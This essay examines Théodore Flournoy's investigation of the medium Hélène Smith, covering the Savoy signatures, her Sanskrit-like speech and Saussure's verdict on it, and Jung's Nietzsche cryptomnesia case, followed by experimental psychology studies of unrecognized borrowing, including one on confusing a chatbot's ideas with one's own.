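The case Flournoy found hardest to settle began on 12 February 1899. Smith saw a village among vineyards and a little old man in buckled shoes coming down a rocky road. He took hold of her hand, and she slowly wrote "Chaumontet, syndic" in an unfamiliar script. A syndic was the head of a village in Savoy. She read the name Chessenaz on a signpost and heard the man say he had held office in 1839. Leopold told Flournoy to look for the signature in the village. Two weeks later Smith saw the old man again, with a priest he called Burnier, and on 19 March the priest wrote a greeting with her hand.

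Chessenaz was a small village 26 kilometres from Geneva. Flournoy wrote to the mayor, who answered that Jean Chaumontet had been syndic in 1838 and 1839 and that André Burnier had been the priest from 1824 to 1841. The mayor enclosed a payment order from 1838 with both men's signatures. Flournoy found their resemblance to Smith's writing "quite remarkable" and printed the signatures and her writing together so that readers could judge.

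The names, offices and dates match perfectly. The handwriting is harder to assess because Flournoy mentions no handwriting expert. Country priests of one generation also often learned similar handwriting, so some resemblance would be likely even if Smith had no sample to copy. But she had reproduced Marie Antoinette's handwriting far less accurately, even though printed facsimiles of the queen's signature existed.

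Flournoy first suspected that Smith had once seen papers signed by the two men, a suggestion that made her angry. Her family had connections in that part of Savoy and a cousin in Frangy, the town nearest Chessenaz, and she had made a short trip to the area about twelve years earlier. She replied that she had a good memory, that nobody had shown her any such document, and that she would hardly have consulted the archives on holiday.

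She would not have needed the archives, because families keep certificates and, according to the mayor's letter, Burnier signed every certificate of birth, marriage and death in the village during his years there. At a sitting on 21 May 1899, the priest returned to prove his identity by having Smith write out a formal certificate. The first draft included the word *soussigné*, "the undersigned". She spoiled the signature, crossed everything out and spent seven minutes on a second version. One would expect this kind of legal phrasing from someone who remembered an official paper.

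This is only a plausible route, and it accounts for the priest better than for the syndic. It also doesn't rule out deliberate preparation, because a letter to the cousin could have produced the same facts. Flournoy presented the evidence and told his readers to draw whatever conclusion they pleased.

### Nietzsche's rabbits

In one case from outside the séance room, two texts match closely and a witness knew that the later author had read the earlier text. According to Goldsmith, Flournoy's book strongly influenced the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung, who took up cryptomnesia in his 1902 dissertation on a medium. Jung compared a scene in Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* with an extract from a ship's log of 1686, which Justinus Kerner, a German doctor and poet who collected reports of ghosts and visions, had printed in the 1830s.

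| | Kerner's ship's log | Nietzsche |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The volcanic island of Stromboli | An island with a smoking mountain |
| Who lands | Four captains and a merchant | A ship's crew |
| Purpose | To shoot rabbits | To shoot rabbits |
| When | Three o'clock, as they call the men back to the ship | About noon, when captain and crew are together again |
| What they see | Two men flying through the air | One man flying through the air |
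| Where he or they go | Into the crater | Towards the volcano |
| Whom they recognize | Two acquaintances from London | Zarathustra |

The rabbits point to a forgotten source, as Sivrouka does in the Indian romance. Any writer sending a prophet down to hell might think of a flying figure and a volcano, but the story doesn't need rabbits. Jung argued that a deliberate plagiarist would have removed such a prosaic detail.

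Jung then wrote to Nietzsche's sister, Elisabeth. He reported in his dissertation that, by her account, Nietzsche had taken a lively interest in Kerner between the ages of 12 and 15, at their grandfather's house, and certainly not later. Nietzsche would then have written the scene about 25 years after reading Kerner. In a later retelling attributed to Jung, which *jung and neitzchesome thoughts* (2016) reproduces, Nietzsche read the book with his sister at the age of 11 and copied the incident "almost word for word". But the two passages share a sequence of events more than their wording, and the age of 11 is outside the range Elisabeth gave. Jung apparently came to remember the passages as more alike than they were.

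Elisabeth is also a doubtful witness, since she forged and altered some of her brother's letters. She was recalling his reading from more than forty years earlier, and she vouched for his interest in Kerner, not for this particular page. But she had no obvious reason to invent a story that made him look less original. Her evidence is much better than anything Flournoy had for de Marlès, since no relative, friend or librarian could place that book near Smith.

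Both discoveries depended on luck. Jung recognized the scene because he had happened to read Kerner. Gramantieri's *Carl Gustav Jung e la Veggente di Prevorst* notes that Kerner's work had interested Jung since his university years. Flournoy opened de Marlès by accident after the specialists had been unable to help him. Simandini herself may come from an equally obscure book, and she would still look like Smith's invention if no investigator had happened to read it.

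## The Sanskrit-like speech and what the Sanskrit scholars concluded

Simandini's speech is harder to explain than her story, because some of its words are real Sanskrit. Smith and her family could not remember her ever studying the language or meeting anyone who knew it. Most of what she said in the role only sounded rather like Sanskrit, and Flournoy called such speech Sanskritoid. The French original of his book, *Des Indes à la planète Mars* (Flournoy, 1900), includes much more of what the scholars told him about her speech than the English edition does.

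### What the listeners wrote down

The sitters heard Sanskritoid in about thirty scenes over four years, beginning on 6 March 1895, but failed to record most of it. Smith spoke it quickly and indistinctly, none of them knew the language, and nobody got a word-for-word translation. Their notes give many alternative versions of what she said. In one scene they could not decide whether she had said *priya*, *priva* or *prira*, and only *priya* is Sanskrit for "beloved".

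The transcriptions also depended on who was listening. At a séance in 1897, a Sanskrit scholar sat beside Smith while she sang and wrote down *vasanta*, the Sanskrit for "spring". The next year, Smith wrote down part of a song she had heard Simandini sing in a vision, including *vassen iata*. She may have sung the word more clearly for the scholar, or he may have corrected it without noticing, as people do when they hear a familiar language spoken badly. A real Sanskrit word is therefore better evidence when someone who knew no Sanskrit wrote it down.

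The scholar was Saussure, now counted among the founders of modern linguistics. Flournoy also consulted Paul Oltramare, who studied Indian religion; Auguste Barth, who had looked up de Marlès for him; and a M. Glardon, who spoke fluent Hindustani.

### "Atiêyâ ganapatinâmâ"

Smith's first two words of Sanskritoid were *atiêyâ ganapatinâmâ*. As Simandini, she said them solemnly to her dead husband, with a gesture of blessing. Flournoy sent them to Oltramare without saying where they came from. Oltramare found the second word easy to interpret, and he and Glardon both read it as "who bears the name of Ganapati" (another name for the god Ganesha). Saussure thought its two parts, the god's name and *nâmâ*, "name", were joined somehow or other, though not necessarily wrongly. He found it curious that a phrase containing a god's name came with a religious gesture. But the words only loosely match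 the gesture, because "named Ganapati" is a description and not a blessing.

Nobody could read *atiêyâ* with any confidence. Oltramare said it did not look Indian and offered, without guaranteeing it, a term for women who had miscarried. Saussure came to think that Smith had invented it as she invented Martian. In a letter of June 1896, which Cooper translates, he imagined her wanting to say *je vous bénis au nom de Ganapati*, "I bless you in the name of Ganapati", while forbidding herself to use French words:

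- For *je* she says *a*, perhaps half of the English "I".
- The English word brings English word order with it, so "bless you" follows. *Tiê*, "bless", is invented, and *yâ* is the English "you" with a more Sanskrit vowel.
- *Ganapati* she must have met somewhere, and she uses it unchanged.
- *Nâmâ* comes from the German *Name* or from a Sanskrit word she had seen, and it stands last, as in the German *in Gottes Namen*.

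This explanation uses four languages to account for two words, and it is open to the same objection as Henry's Martian etymologies. Unlike Henry, Saussure called his explanation only an illustration and said he attached no importance to the particular phrase. Cooper values the letter because it contains an early form of Saussure's later ideas about how speakers choose and arrange words.

Flournoy pointed out that Smith had given up English after two lessons. He preferred to derive *atiêyâ* from *atiou*, the French "atishoo", because people bless someone who sneezes. Henry suggested *adhyâya*, "chapter", which heads the divisions of many Indian books, often near an opening invocation to Ganesha. His suggestion is a guess, but it is attractive because *a-dhyâ-ya* and *a-tiê-yâ* have the same number of syllables and a book would explain why the two words came together. The four readings of *atiêyâ*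 show how little evidence the scholars had.

### A lover's farewell

On 15 September 1895, Simandini sighed and sobbed as she spoke to her husband, who was about to leave on a journey. When Flournoy asked what she had said, Leopold told the sitters to find out for themselves and claimed not to know Sanskrit. Then, just before Smith woke, he hurriedly dictated a French version, which he said he had taken from her feelings rather than her words. In English it is "My good, my excellent, my beloved Sivrouka, without you where to find happiness?"

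The table follows the order of her words, leaving out an opening *ou* and her husband's name.

| What the sitters wrote | Saussure's reading |
|---|---|
| *mama priya* | "My beloved", correct |
| *mama radisivou* | None, apart from *mama*, "my" |
| *mama sadiou* | "My good one", if corrected to *sâdho* |
| *apa tava* | *Tava* is "of you", but the phrase is a "pure barbarism" if it was meant as "far from you" |
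| *vasignadamasa, simia damasa* | None |
| *bagda* | The first syllable suggests *bhâga*, "happiness" |

Leopold gave his translation minutes after the speech, before any scholar had seen it, so he cannot have fitted it to Saussure's. "Beloved", "good" and perhaps "happiness" appear in both translations. If Leopold was part of Smith's own mind, as Flournoy believed, she knew what a few of her words meant. The evidence is thin, because endearments suit almost any love scene and Saussure knew Leopold's translation when he looked for matches.

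The scholars' knowledge of the scene also influenced how they interpreted other words. On 2 February 1896 Smith took Flournoy's hand, studied the lines on it and said *tvandastroum*, among other things. Glardon compared this to *tandurust*, a Hindustani word of Persian origin meaning "in good health", but warned that the resemblance might be a coincidence. Flournoy doubted that Glardon would have thought of health if he had not known that she was reading a palm. In another scene, Simandini said *kana* to her monkey Mitidja. One suggestion was that the word was an endearment, but Glardon corrected it to *khana* and thought she was offering the monkey food.

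Saussure knew how easily he could read meaning into the speech himself. From the very confused words of a scene in December 1895, he put together something like "from today, of you, Sivrouka, wife, not another day". He then remarked that this had almost nothing to do with the scene, in which a husband was scolding his wife, and that looking for continuous sense was "a simple game".

### The best words

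Several single words are much harder to explain as this kind of invention. Smith said *smayamana*, Sanskrit for "smiling", while talking in French over an album of Oriental views, and Lemaître wrote it down at once. Saussure thought it was perhaps the best thing she ever produced. It has four syllables and begins with two consonants, a combination she usually avoided, and it is a participle, a grammatical form she could hardly have arrived at by chance.

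On another occasion she said *bahava santas*, which is close to *bahavah santas*, correct Sanskrit for "being many" with both words in the plural. But in a French sentence about her father, she used *mon pitaram* as the subject, although *pitaram* is the form of "father" used for the object of a verb. She apparently knew some forms whole, without knowing what their endings were for.

She also spoke of "the most beautiful *sumanas* of our garden". Saussure recognized *sumanas* as a word meaning "benevolent" that nearly every Sanskrit grammar cites, sometimes as a model for declension. Flournoy noted only that Smith seemed to mean a plant. But Sanskrit dictionaries also give *sumanas* as a word for flowers, especially jasmine, so she may have used it correctly. If she did, she would not have learned that meaning from a grammar that printed the word only to show its endings.

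### Saussure's verdict

When Flournoy asked whether the speech was Sanskrit, Saussure answered "evidently no". He called it a *méli-mélo*, a jumble of syllables. It contained runs of eight to ten syllables that formed part of a sentence, mostly exclamations such as *mama soukha*, "my delight". The remaining syllables meant nothing but never conflicted with the general shape of Sanskrit words.

He added that this likeness was worth less than it seemed. Smith used simple syllables and used the vowel *a* very often. He estimated that *a* is about four times as common in Sanskrit as all the other vowels together, so anyone who strings together three or four syllables with *a* will come close to some Sanskrit word. In the farewell of September 1895, as Flournoy printed it, 26 of the 40 vowels are *a*.

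To let readers who knew no Sanskrit judge for themselves, Saussure wrote a passage that resembled Latin in the way Smith's speech resembled Sanskrit. It includes the words *domina mea sorôre forinda inde deo inde sini godio*. Some words in the passage are correct Latin, such as *domina*, "lady". Others are half right, such as *ogurio*, and others, such as *dinata*, are not Latin words at all. A few words occasionally fit together, but never a whole sentence. Distinctive endings such as *-orum* and *-ibus* never appear, nor do words with awkward groups of consonants, such as *somnus*. Like Smith's speech, the passage does not mix in a third language or anything that clashes with the one it imitates.

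He also objected to the story itself. In Indian plays, kings speak Sanskrit, but nearly all women, including the kings' wives, answer in Prakrit, the everyday language. Simandini was not speaking Prakrit, because *priya* would have lost its *r* in that language. Sanskrit as he knew it also did not allow "my dear Sivrouka", her favourite expression. He joked that an Arab girl might not have had time to learn her husband's language properly before she died on his pyre.

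Flournoy disagreed with one of Saussure's conclusions, that Smith replaced French words one by one, as in Martian, and used Sanskrit when she had some. Leopold never supplied a literal translation like those Esenale gave for Martian, and Flournoy concluded that most of the syllables had no meaning. He compared them to the rapid Martian that nobody could write down. He added that scholars could check a translation from an Indian language but not one from Martian. The risk of being checked would give a deliberate impostor just as good a reason to avoid translating.

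The scholars' agreement establishes that Smith had fragments of Sanskrit but no command of its grammar, though not how she got those fragments. One of Saussure's observations even seemed to imply that she knew far more about the language than her mistakes suggested.

### The missing *f*

Sanskrit has no *f*, and none appears in the Sanskritoid that the sitters collected. Saussure thought this important because someone freely inventing Sanskrit, without knowing that it lacks *f*, would have no reason to avoid such an ordinary consonant. In Flournoy's book, he put the odds against avoiding it by accident at twenty to one. Cooper, translating from Saussure's papers, gives a hundred to one, so Saussure probably did not mean the figure literally.

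Flournoy replied that Sanskrit also lacks the French *u*, the vowel of *tu*, which Smith used in *bahu* and *sumanas*. If she had known the language, from a teacher or a former life, he argued, she would have avoided that sound as well as *f*. He supposed that she had seen a table of the Sanskrit alphabet and unconsciously noticed that it had no *f*, but could not tell from it that the letter *u* stood for a different sound. This is possible, though she would have had to take in a lot from a table of unfamiliar letters.

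Henry did not believe it. He thought Smith's whole effort went into not speaking French, and that she avoided *f* because it is the first letter of *français*. He also had a better argument that doesn't depend on this one. Martian has almost no *f* either, only six or seven in 300 words, and at that rate you would expect fewer than one in the forty or so words of Sanskritoid he counted.

By his figures, seven in 300 Martian words contain an *f*. At that rate, the chance that forty words will contain none is (293/300)⁴⁰, or about 39 per cent. Saussure's odds of twenty to one would require an *f* in about one word in fourteen, three times the Martian rate. Given how rarely Smith used *f* in words she made up, its absence here is almost no evidence about whether she knew Sanskrit.

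The scarcity of *f* in Martian still needs an explanation. The suggestion that Smith avoided the letter because it begins *français* is not convincing, because a speaker trying not to sound French would do better to drop the French *u*, which she kept. Nobody has found a way to test whether she connected *f* with the name of her language.

The literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov nevertheless accepted Henry's explanation in a 1977 book that Cooper discusses at length. Todorov saw the *f* as a symbol of "French" and thought Saussure had missed this because he expected everything to work like a language. He accused Saussure of repressing the symbol so strongly that Saussure preferred to leave room for the supernatural. Saussure did leave the *f* unexplained, but he had written in 1896 that Smith's main rule was to avoid seeming French, and he never claimed she had lived before. Flournoy printed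 a natural explanation directly after Saussure's remark.

Cooper objects that Todorov's symbol explains a single missing sound, while Saussure tried to explain how whole phrases came about. Symbols are also easy to find. Cooper invents one, in which Smith says *a* so often because *Indes*, "India", begins with a similar vowel.

Cooper thinks that *f* is hard to say and *a* is easy. He cites Felicitas Goodman's 1969 study of glossolalia in four cultural settings, whose data contain many *a*'s and no *f*. This makes Smith's missing *f* look even less special, but effort is a doubtful reason for it, because Smith constantly said *v*, as in *tava* and *Sivrouka*, and *v* puts the lip and teeth in the same position as *f*. The same fact counts against F. C. Conybeare, an early reviewer of Henry's book, who suggested that Smith's lips became paralysed in trance. Ease cannot explain the *a*'s either.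 Cooper says Martian is also full of them, but in Flournoy's count *a* and *o* together made up under 19 per cent of its vowels.

Imitation is a better explanation for the *a*'s. If Smith filled the gaps with syllables modelled on the few real words she had, such as *mama* and *priya*, her nonsense would have many *a*'s. It would also have little *f*, because those words had none, even if she had never noticed that Sanskrit lacks it.

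### A grammar in the house

Flournoy long thought that Smith had learned her Sanskrit by ear, perhaps as a child living near a student who recited texts aloud with their French translation. He found no such student, and a question from Saussure helped change his mind. Saussure asked whether Smith pronounced *bahu* with the sound *ou*, as in Sanskrit, or with the French *u*, which would be a flagrant sign that she was repeating something she had seen in print. Flournoy had no doubt that she used the French *u*. This is better evidence than an interpretation made afterwards, because Saussure had said what each answer would mean before he knew it. It does not quite rule out that she learned the word by ear, since someone reading aloud without knowing the Sanskrit pronunciation would have made the same mistake.

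Her handwriting is stronger evidence. Single characters of Devanagari, the script in which Sanskrit is usually printed, sometimes appeared in her letters and even in labels and invoices at work, which astonished her. She wrote *discutaient* with a Sanskrit *u* and began *rubis*, "ruby", with the character for *ru*, giving the *u* its French sound in both. Flournoy found seven of the ten Sanskrit numerals in her ordinary writing. But she never wrote a whole word in the script. When she wrote *radyiva*, for *râjîva*, the blue lotus, only the first letter was in Devanagari.

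In Devanagari a horizontal bar joins the letters of a word, and Glardon remarked that Indians drew it before anything else. Smith left it out. People who had learned to write Sanskrit would hardly forget the bar and remember the letters. She also began French words with a sign for *i* that Sanskrit writers place to the left of a consonant but pronounce after it. Flournoy thought that a curious person with a fair visual memory could learn as much of the script as Smith knew by looking for a few moments at the first two or three pages of a grammar, where the alphabet appears in a table.

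He guessed that some spiritist had shown Smith a grammar or dictionary just after a séance, when she was suggestible and might not remember it later. In 1900 he had no positive evidence for this. According to Psi Encyclopedia, he argued that the grammar belonged to someone at whose house she had held some of her sittings. That would put a suitable book within her reach, which he could not show for de Marlès's book. It would not prove that she had read the grammar, and the encyclopedia mentions no witness who saw her open it.

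Flournoy also considered whether Smith could have taken the Sanskrit from the mind of someone at her séances. Saussure and Glardon attended only four of them between them, after she had produced most of the texts and the examples of Sanskrit letters that Flournoy printed. Flournoy had gone to the first few lessons of a Sanskrit course more than twenty-five years earlier, but he remembered so little that he did not recognize the letters when she wrote them. He had studied Hebrew for a year during the same period, and he pointed out that she had never produced any Hebrew.

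### Richet's objection and Chari's reassessment

Henry, a professor of Sanskrit, reckoned that barely fifteen of Smith's forty words made sense. She had not learned a whole language, and fifteen words and a general impression of the sound would not take long to acquire. This answers Charles Richet's 1922 objection, reported by Psi Encyclopedia, that the grammar book explained nothing because Smith would hardly have had time during the séances to study it and learn a whole new language.

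Barth's grandmother had done much the same with French. She grew up in Alsace during the wars of the French Revolution and was ashamed that she could not speak to the soldiers passing through, so she made up a speech of about ten lines that sounded more or less French. She could still recite it in extreme old age. It began with *Je peux pas dire en français*, "I can't say in French", and went on in invented syllables, with a real word such as *vinaigre* here and there. Barth thought that imagination could produce such speech from a very small starting point.

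Still, Richet's objection has some force against the idea that she learned her Sanskrit from a single glance at a grammar. The opening pages might teach the letters, but they would probably not contain *priya*, *soukha*, *smayamana* and *bahavah santas*, or explain that *sumanas* can be a flower. Flournoy had to suppose that she had also seen translated examples further on. It is easier to believe that she spent an evening with a grammar and a dictionary, and she could have done so on purpose. Her mistakes are not evidence against deliberate study, because a hurried impostor would probably also have mispronounced *u* and missed the bar.

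The Indian philosopher and parapsychologist C. T. K. Chari discussed the Sanskrit-like speech in an essay for the 1963 edition of Flournoy's book. Psi Encyclopedia counts him among Flournoy's defenders because he concluded that Smith probably knew some genuine Sanskrit words and that her subconscious had created other parts of the speech. His conclusion agrees with Saussure's about the Sanskrit fragments, but the words alone cannot show that her subconscious created the rest.

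## Laboratory studies of unrecognized borrowing and of invention

Flournoy rarely knew what Smith had read, so he could seldom show what she had forgotten. Experimenters avoid this problem by supplying the material themselves. Since 1989 psychologists have given people words and ideas, waited, and counted how many they later claimed as their own. Others have asked people to invent animals or words and looked for what they had reused. Most participants were students, and nearly all were awake rather than in a trance like Smith's.

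### Taking turns

Brown and Murphy published the first of these experiments in 1989. The Marginalian (2014) quotes Kellogg's summary of it. Groups of four students took turns naming members of a category, such as kinds of bird. Each student then tried to recall only their own examples. Finally, each had to produce examples that nobody in the group had mentioned. At the recall stage, three-quarters of the students made at least one error.

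The error rates per answer were much lower, between about 3 and 9 per cent. *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* (Elliman, 2009), a student paper that reviews the field, gives 9 per cent for the last stage. Even at these rates, many people can still make at least one error. If someone gives 16 answers, each with an 8 per cent chance of being borrowed, the chance of at least one borrowing is 1 − 0.92¹⁶, or about 74 per cent.

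Some repetition would happen by chance, because anyone listing birds may think of a canary without having heard another student say it. Elliman reports that the students still repeated each other's examples more often than chance would predict. They repeated their own less often, perhaps because people usually recognize what they have produced better than what they have only heard.

In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), Marsh and Bower found much more borrowing when they used word puzzles. Participants took turns with a computer finding words in four puzzles, then tried to recall their own words and to find new ones. The rate of borrowing depended on the delay and on how thoroughly participants had processed the words. But a puzzle contains a limited number of words, so a participant could easily find one of the computer's words without remembering it.

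### How people judge where a memory came from

Source monitoring is the mental process of judging where a memory or idea came from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay proposed in 1993 that memories do not come with labels naming their sources, so people work out the source from whatever else they remember, such as a voice, a place, a feeling or the effort of thinking. People who remember a voice probably heard the idea from someone else, while those who remember the effort probably thought of it themselves.

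Many of these judgements are quick and automatic, but people can also make them slowly and deliberately. *Memory of Fictional Information* gives the example of someone who remembers sitting in a certain armchair with a novel, and so realizes that a piece of information came from fiction. In *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), Gingerich and Sullivan reviewed two decades of experiments and considered source monitoring the most plausible explanation of unrecognized borrowing.

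*The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task* (Marsh, Ward and Landau, 1999) summarizes experiments in which Marsh, Landau and Hicks tested the theory in 1997. Small groups thought of ways to improve their university and to reduce traffic accidents. A week later, each participant had to give four new ideas on each subject, and about 20 per cent of these ideas had already come up in the first session. When the researchers then showed participants a mixture of old and new ideas and asked where each had come from, participants mistook old ideas for new ones at most a few per cent of the time.

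The participants could therefore have recognized most of the borrowed ideas, but they did not check while they were busy inventing. Elliman reports that they borrowed less when told to consider their sources carefully or when alone with the experimenter, and more when they had to hurry. Distraction also affected borrowing in one of the three experiments in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*.

It is easy to believe that Smith borrowed things during her séances without noticing, because a medium who is acting a part in front of an audience has little opportunity to check her sources. Her failure to recognize de Marlès's book afterwards is harder to explain. Flournoy's suspicion gave her good reason to search her memory while she was awake, and direct questions of this kind removed most of the errors in the experiment. If Smith was honest, she had forgotten her source much more completely than the participants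 had forgotten theirs.

Borrowing may also depend on who suggested the idea. Elliman describes an experiment by Bink and colleagues, who gave participants ideas about traffic accidents and arbitrarily attributed some to town planners and others to students. Participants later presented the planners' ideas as new at a rate of 13 per cent, against 8 per cent for the students'. Smith's sitters included a professor and a schoolteacher, so their remarks may have been especially likely to reappear in her visions, though the difference in the experiment was small.

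Marsh and Bower had proposed a simpler theory, in which people judge where an idea came from by how strongly they remember it. If the memory is weak, the idea seems new. If it is very strong, the idea seems to be their own, and if it is in between, the idea seems to be somebody else's. Elliman describes a test in which either the participants or the computer gave all their answers first, and the other followed after a 20-minute gap. As the theory predicts, participants claimed more of the computer's answers when their memories of their own answers were older and therefore weaker.

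### Improving someone else's idea

Memory strength cannot be the whole explanation, because some ways of strengthening a memory do not increase borrowing. In *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005) had groups think of unusual uses for everyday objects. The participants then suggested improvements to a quarter of the ideas, imagined another quarter, and heard another quarter again. Participants who had improved other people's ideas often later remembered them as their own, but imagining an idea had no such effect. In this and later experiments, imagining ideas helped people recall their own correctly as much as improving them did.

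Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, asked whether people claim other people's ideas after improving them because they have fitted those ideas to their own lives. Groups of four again produced ideas, and each participant then wrote three improvements to some of them. The improvements had to suit the participant for some ideas and someone over 65 for others. A week later, participants tried to recall only their own ideas. The table shows the average number of other people's ideas they included, out of a possible 12 in each column.

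| Subject of the ideas | Improved for oneself | Improved for an older person | Imagined | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects (27 people) | 1.37 | 1.35 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| University, city and student life (29 people) | 1.59 | 1.59 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

In the first experiment, participants claimed as their own about 11 per cent of the ideas they had improved and 2 per cent of those they had left alone. It made no difference whom the improvements were for, so personal relevance cannot explain the effect. Perfect and Stark think that improving an idea involves much the same mental work as having one, and that people later mistake the memory of this work for evidence that the idea was theirs.

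Unrecognized borrowing is hard to prevent. In an earlier experiment, improving ideas twice led to up to 13 times as many borrowed ideas as leaving them alone. Elliman reports that when Stark and colleagues offered participants money to avoid other people's ideas, 75 per cent still included at least one among their own, and nobody earned the reward. So people can still make this mistake when they have a good reason to be careful, and a false claim of originality is not in itself evidence of dishonesty.

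Of these experiments, those on improvement come closest to what Flournoy thought Smith did. He believed she worked on her stories between sittings, and someone who spent months developing a prince from a history book might well forget the book. However, the participants mistook other people's ideas for their own, whereas Smith credited hers to spirits and Martians. She also said she had never felt any sign of the mental work Flournoy attributed to her. If Perfect and Stark are right, remembering such work should have made the stories feel like her own.

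People sometimes make the opposite mistake and attribute their own ideas to someone else. When psychologists asked participants to recall a partner's answers, the participants often included some of their own. These errors made up a larger share of what they recalled than borrowed ideas did when they tried to recall their own answers.

### Ideas produced with a chatbot

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) measured how often people mistake a chatbot's ideas and sentences for their own, and the reverse. They gave 184 adults in Britain and the United States eight practical problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and asked for five short ideas on each. The participants then wrote a sentence about every idea. They worked alone on half the ideas and half the sentences, and for the rest they used a chatbot and had to copy its words. About six days later they saw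 their sentences again and had to say whether they had produced the idea alone or with the chatbot's help, and then answer the same question about the sentence.

| Idea from | Sentence from | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% | 79% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% | 80% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% | 89% |

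When participants had written a sentence about one of the chatbot's ideas, they claimed the idea as their own 62 per cent of the time. This resembles the effect of improving another person's idea. When the chatbot had written the sentence about one of the participants' ideas, they gave the chatbot some of the credit 36 per cent of the time.

Participants were also too confident. They rated their certainty about the chatbot's ideas in their own sentences at 80 out of 100 on average, although they were usually wrong. At the end, they overestimated their overall accuracy by about 12 per cent for ideas and 6 per cent for sentences.

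These figures probably exaggerate how much the participants had forgotten. People who had forgotten the source and guessed at random would have been right half the time, so an accuracy of 38 per cent suggests that something misled them. During the test they saw the sentence but not the original idea, and 58 per cent said they had used the writing style as a clue. Anyone who assumed that the idea and the sentence came from the same source would do well when this was true and badly when it was not, which matches the pattern in the table.

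The study still shows that people can credit an outside source with an idea of their own. Smith also had an outside source to credit, because she believed that spirits could supply ideas. But the participants had actually used a chatbot, so both of their possible sources were real. The experiment does not show that a person can invent a speaker, hear him talk for years and never recognize the words as her own.

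### Animals and words from other planets

Flournoy also needed to explain how Smith could invent so much and still produce a Mars so like Geneva. In 1994 Ward asked people to draw animals from a distant planet. According to Marsh and colleagues' summary, the animals were symmetrical and had sense organs and limbs. The results were the same when Ward told people to use their wildest imagination, and when Ward and Sifonis asked for creatures very different from those on Earth. In another experiment, people gave imagined extraterrestrials a more human shape when the instructions described the creatures as intelligent or emotionally complex. Smith's Martians were both, so it isn't surprising that they looked like people.

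Seeing examples further narrows what people invent. In 1996 Marsh, Landau and Hicks showed some participants three creatures that all had four legs, antennae and a tail. These participants gave their own creatures these features much more often than people who had seen no examples, although the researchers had told them not to copy.

One objection is that the task itself reminds people of familiar things, because the word "animal" makes them think of Earth's animals. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* makes a similar criticism and describes an experiment that instead gave people a group of abstract shapes and asked them to add another. The objection applies less to Smith's Martian houses and parties, because she mostly supplied these without being told what to describe.

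Marsh, Ward and Landau used the same approach to study invented words, in four experiments with 332 students. They claimed to have a computer program that made up new names for everyday things, and asked the students to add some of their own. In the first experiment, one group saw names that followed hidden rules. For example, every fruit had a one-syllable, three-letter name ending in *d*. A second group saw the same names shuffled between categories, so that no category had a rule, and a third saw no names. The researchers told the first two groups not to copy any aspect of the examples.

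| Share of new words that fitted the rule | Saw names with rules | Saw shuffled names | Saw no names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of letters | 33% | 12% | 10% |
| Number of syllables | 53% | 34% | 30% |
| Ending | 26% | 8% | 8% |
| Average | 37% | 18% | 16% |

The students who saw no names show how often invented words fit the rules by chance. Henry's etymologies lacked this comparison. Only the difference between 16 and 37 per cent is evidence of borrowing. The difference shrank to four points, 17 against 21 per cent, when students had to learn the names for all six categories before inventing any of their own.

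The third experiment tested whether the students copied because they could not remember what to avoid. Some of them could still see the examples on the screen while they worked. These students could later state more of the rules than students who could no longer see the examples (53 per cent against 43 per cent). They followed the rules no more often, however, even though they had the information they needed. Some may have ignored the instructions, but in a related experiment on borrowed ideas, stricter instructions reduced the copying without stopping it.

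In the fourth experiment, students invented names for pastas, painkillers and chemical elements. They used a typical ending, such as *-i* or *-a* for a pasta, 17 per cent of the time without examples, 33 per cent after seeing real names, and about 11 per cent after seeing names with unusual endings. So people draw on old habits as well as recent examples, and a new example can partly displace a habit. Similarly, in Ultra-Martian, Smith dropped many of her *i*'s and *e*'s after Flournoy complained about them but still put colour words after nouns, as French does.

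*In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism* (Tenpenny and colleagues, 1998) reports an experiment that came even closer to Martian. According to Marsh and colleagues, participants took turns with the experimenter making up extraterrestrial words for things such as sports and four-legged animals. When they later made up more, they did not reuse the words they had seen. Marsh and colleagues explain that these words followed no strong rules, so the participants had no pattern to pick up. People apparently borrow the general form of unfamiliar words more readily than the words themselves.

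This agrees better with Flournoy's account of Martian than with Henry's. Habits such as keeping the length of the French word, or ending future verbs in *-ir*, would be expected from anyone who knew French well and made up words quickly. However, the experiments do not test Henry's specific derivations. The same reliance on familiar patterns probably explains why Martian has French word order, but the experiments do not test this either, because the students had to invent only single words, not sentences or grammar.

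The students also knew they were inventing. They were awake and did not think spirits were involved, yet they still reused old patterns, so the French patterns in Martian are not evidence of a trance.

### Tracing past lives under hypnosis

In the 1970s the Finnish psychiatrist Reima Kampman studied something much more like Smith's trances. He hypnotized students and asked them to go back to before they were born, and some described past lives. When he later hypnotized them again and asked where the stories had come from, some traced them to books they had seen. One girl had sung an old English song while describing a past life. Under the later hypnosis, she said she had come across it while leafing through a book about music.

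Kampman's work supports Flournoy's idea that hypnosis or trance can turn forgotten reading into an imagined past life, but his way of finding the sources has a serious weakness. The first session had already shown that these students, under hypnosis, would describe a life they had never lived if asked. When the hypnotist then asked for a forgotten book, they might have imagined remembering one too. Further questions could have added details to the memory, and the student might have woken up convinced it was real.

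People can make this kind of mistake without hypnosis. Zindulka and colleagues mixed the participants' sentences with others they had never seen. Participants claimed to remember working on 39 per cent of the unfamiliar sentences about a problem they had worked on, but only 18 per cent of those about a new problem. Knowing the subject made a false memory more likely. If Smith had agreed, after years of argument, that she had once seen de Marlès's book, her agreement would also have been weak evidence that she had.

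A researcher can at least check whether the book exists and contains the song. If the girl named the book before anyone suggested it, she had probably seen it or heard about it. She could still have come across it after the first session or known about it all along. To rule out these possibilities, the researcher would need evidence from outside the hypnosis, such as a dated library record or a relative who remembered the book.

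### A week or many years?

In most of these experiments, participants borrowed short ideas or parts of words after a week at most. Flournoy's explanation requires Smith to have remembered a prince's name, a fortress and a date, perhaps for many years. Longer delays increase some kinds of borrowing because people forget the source. But people also forget the material, and cryptomnesia requires them to remember it after forgetting where it came from.

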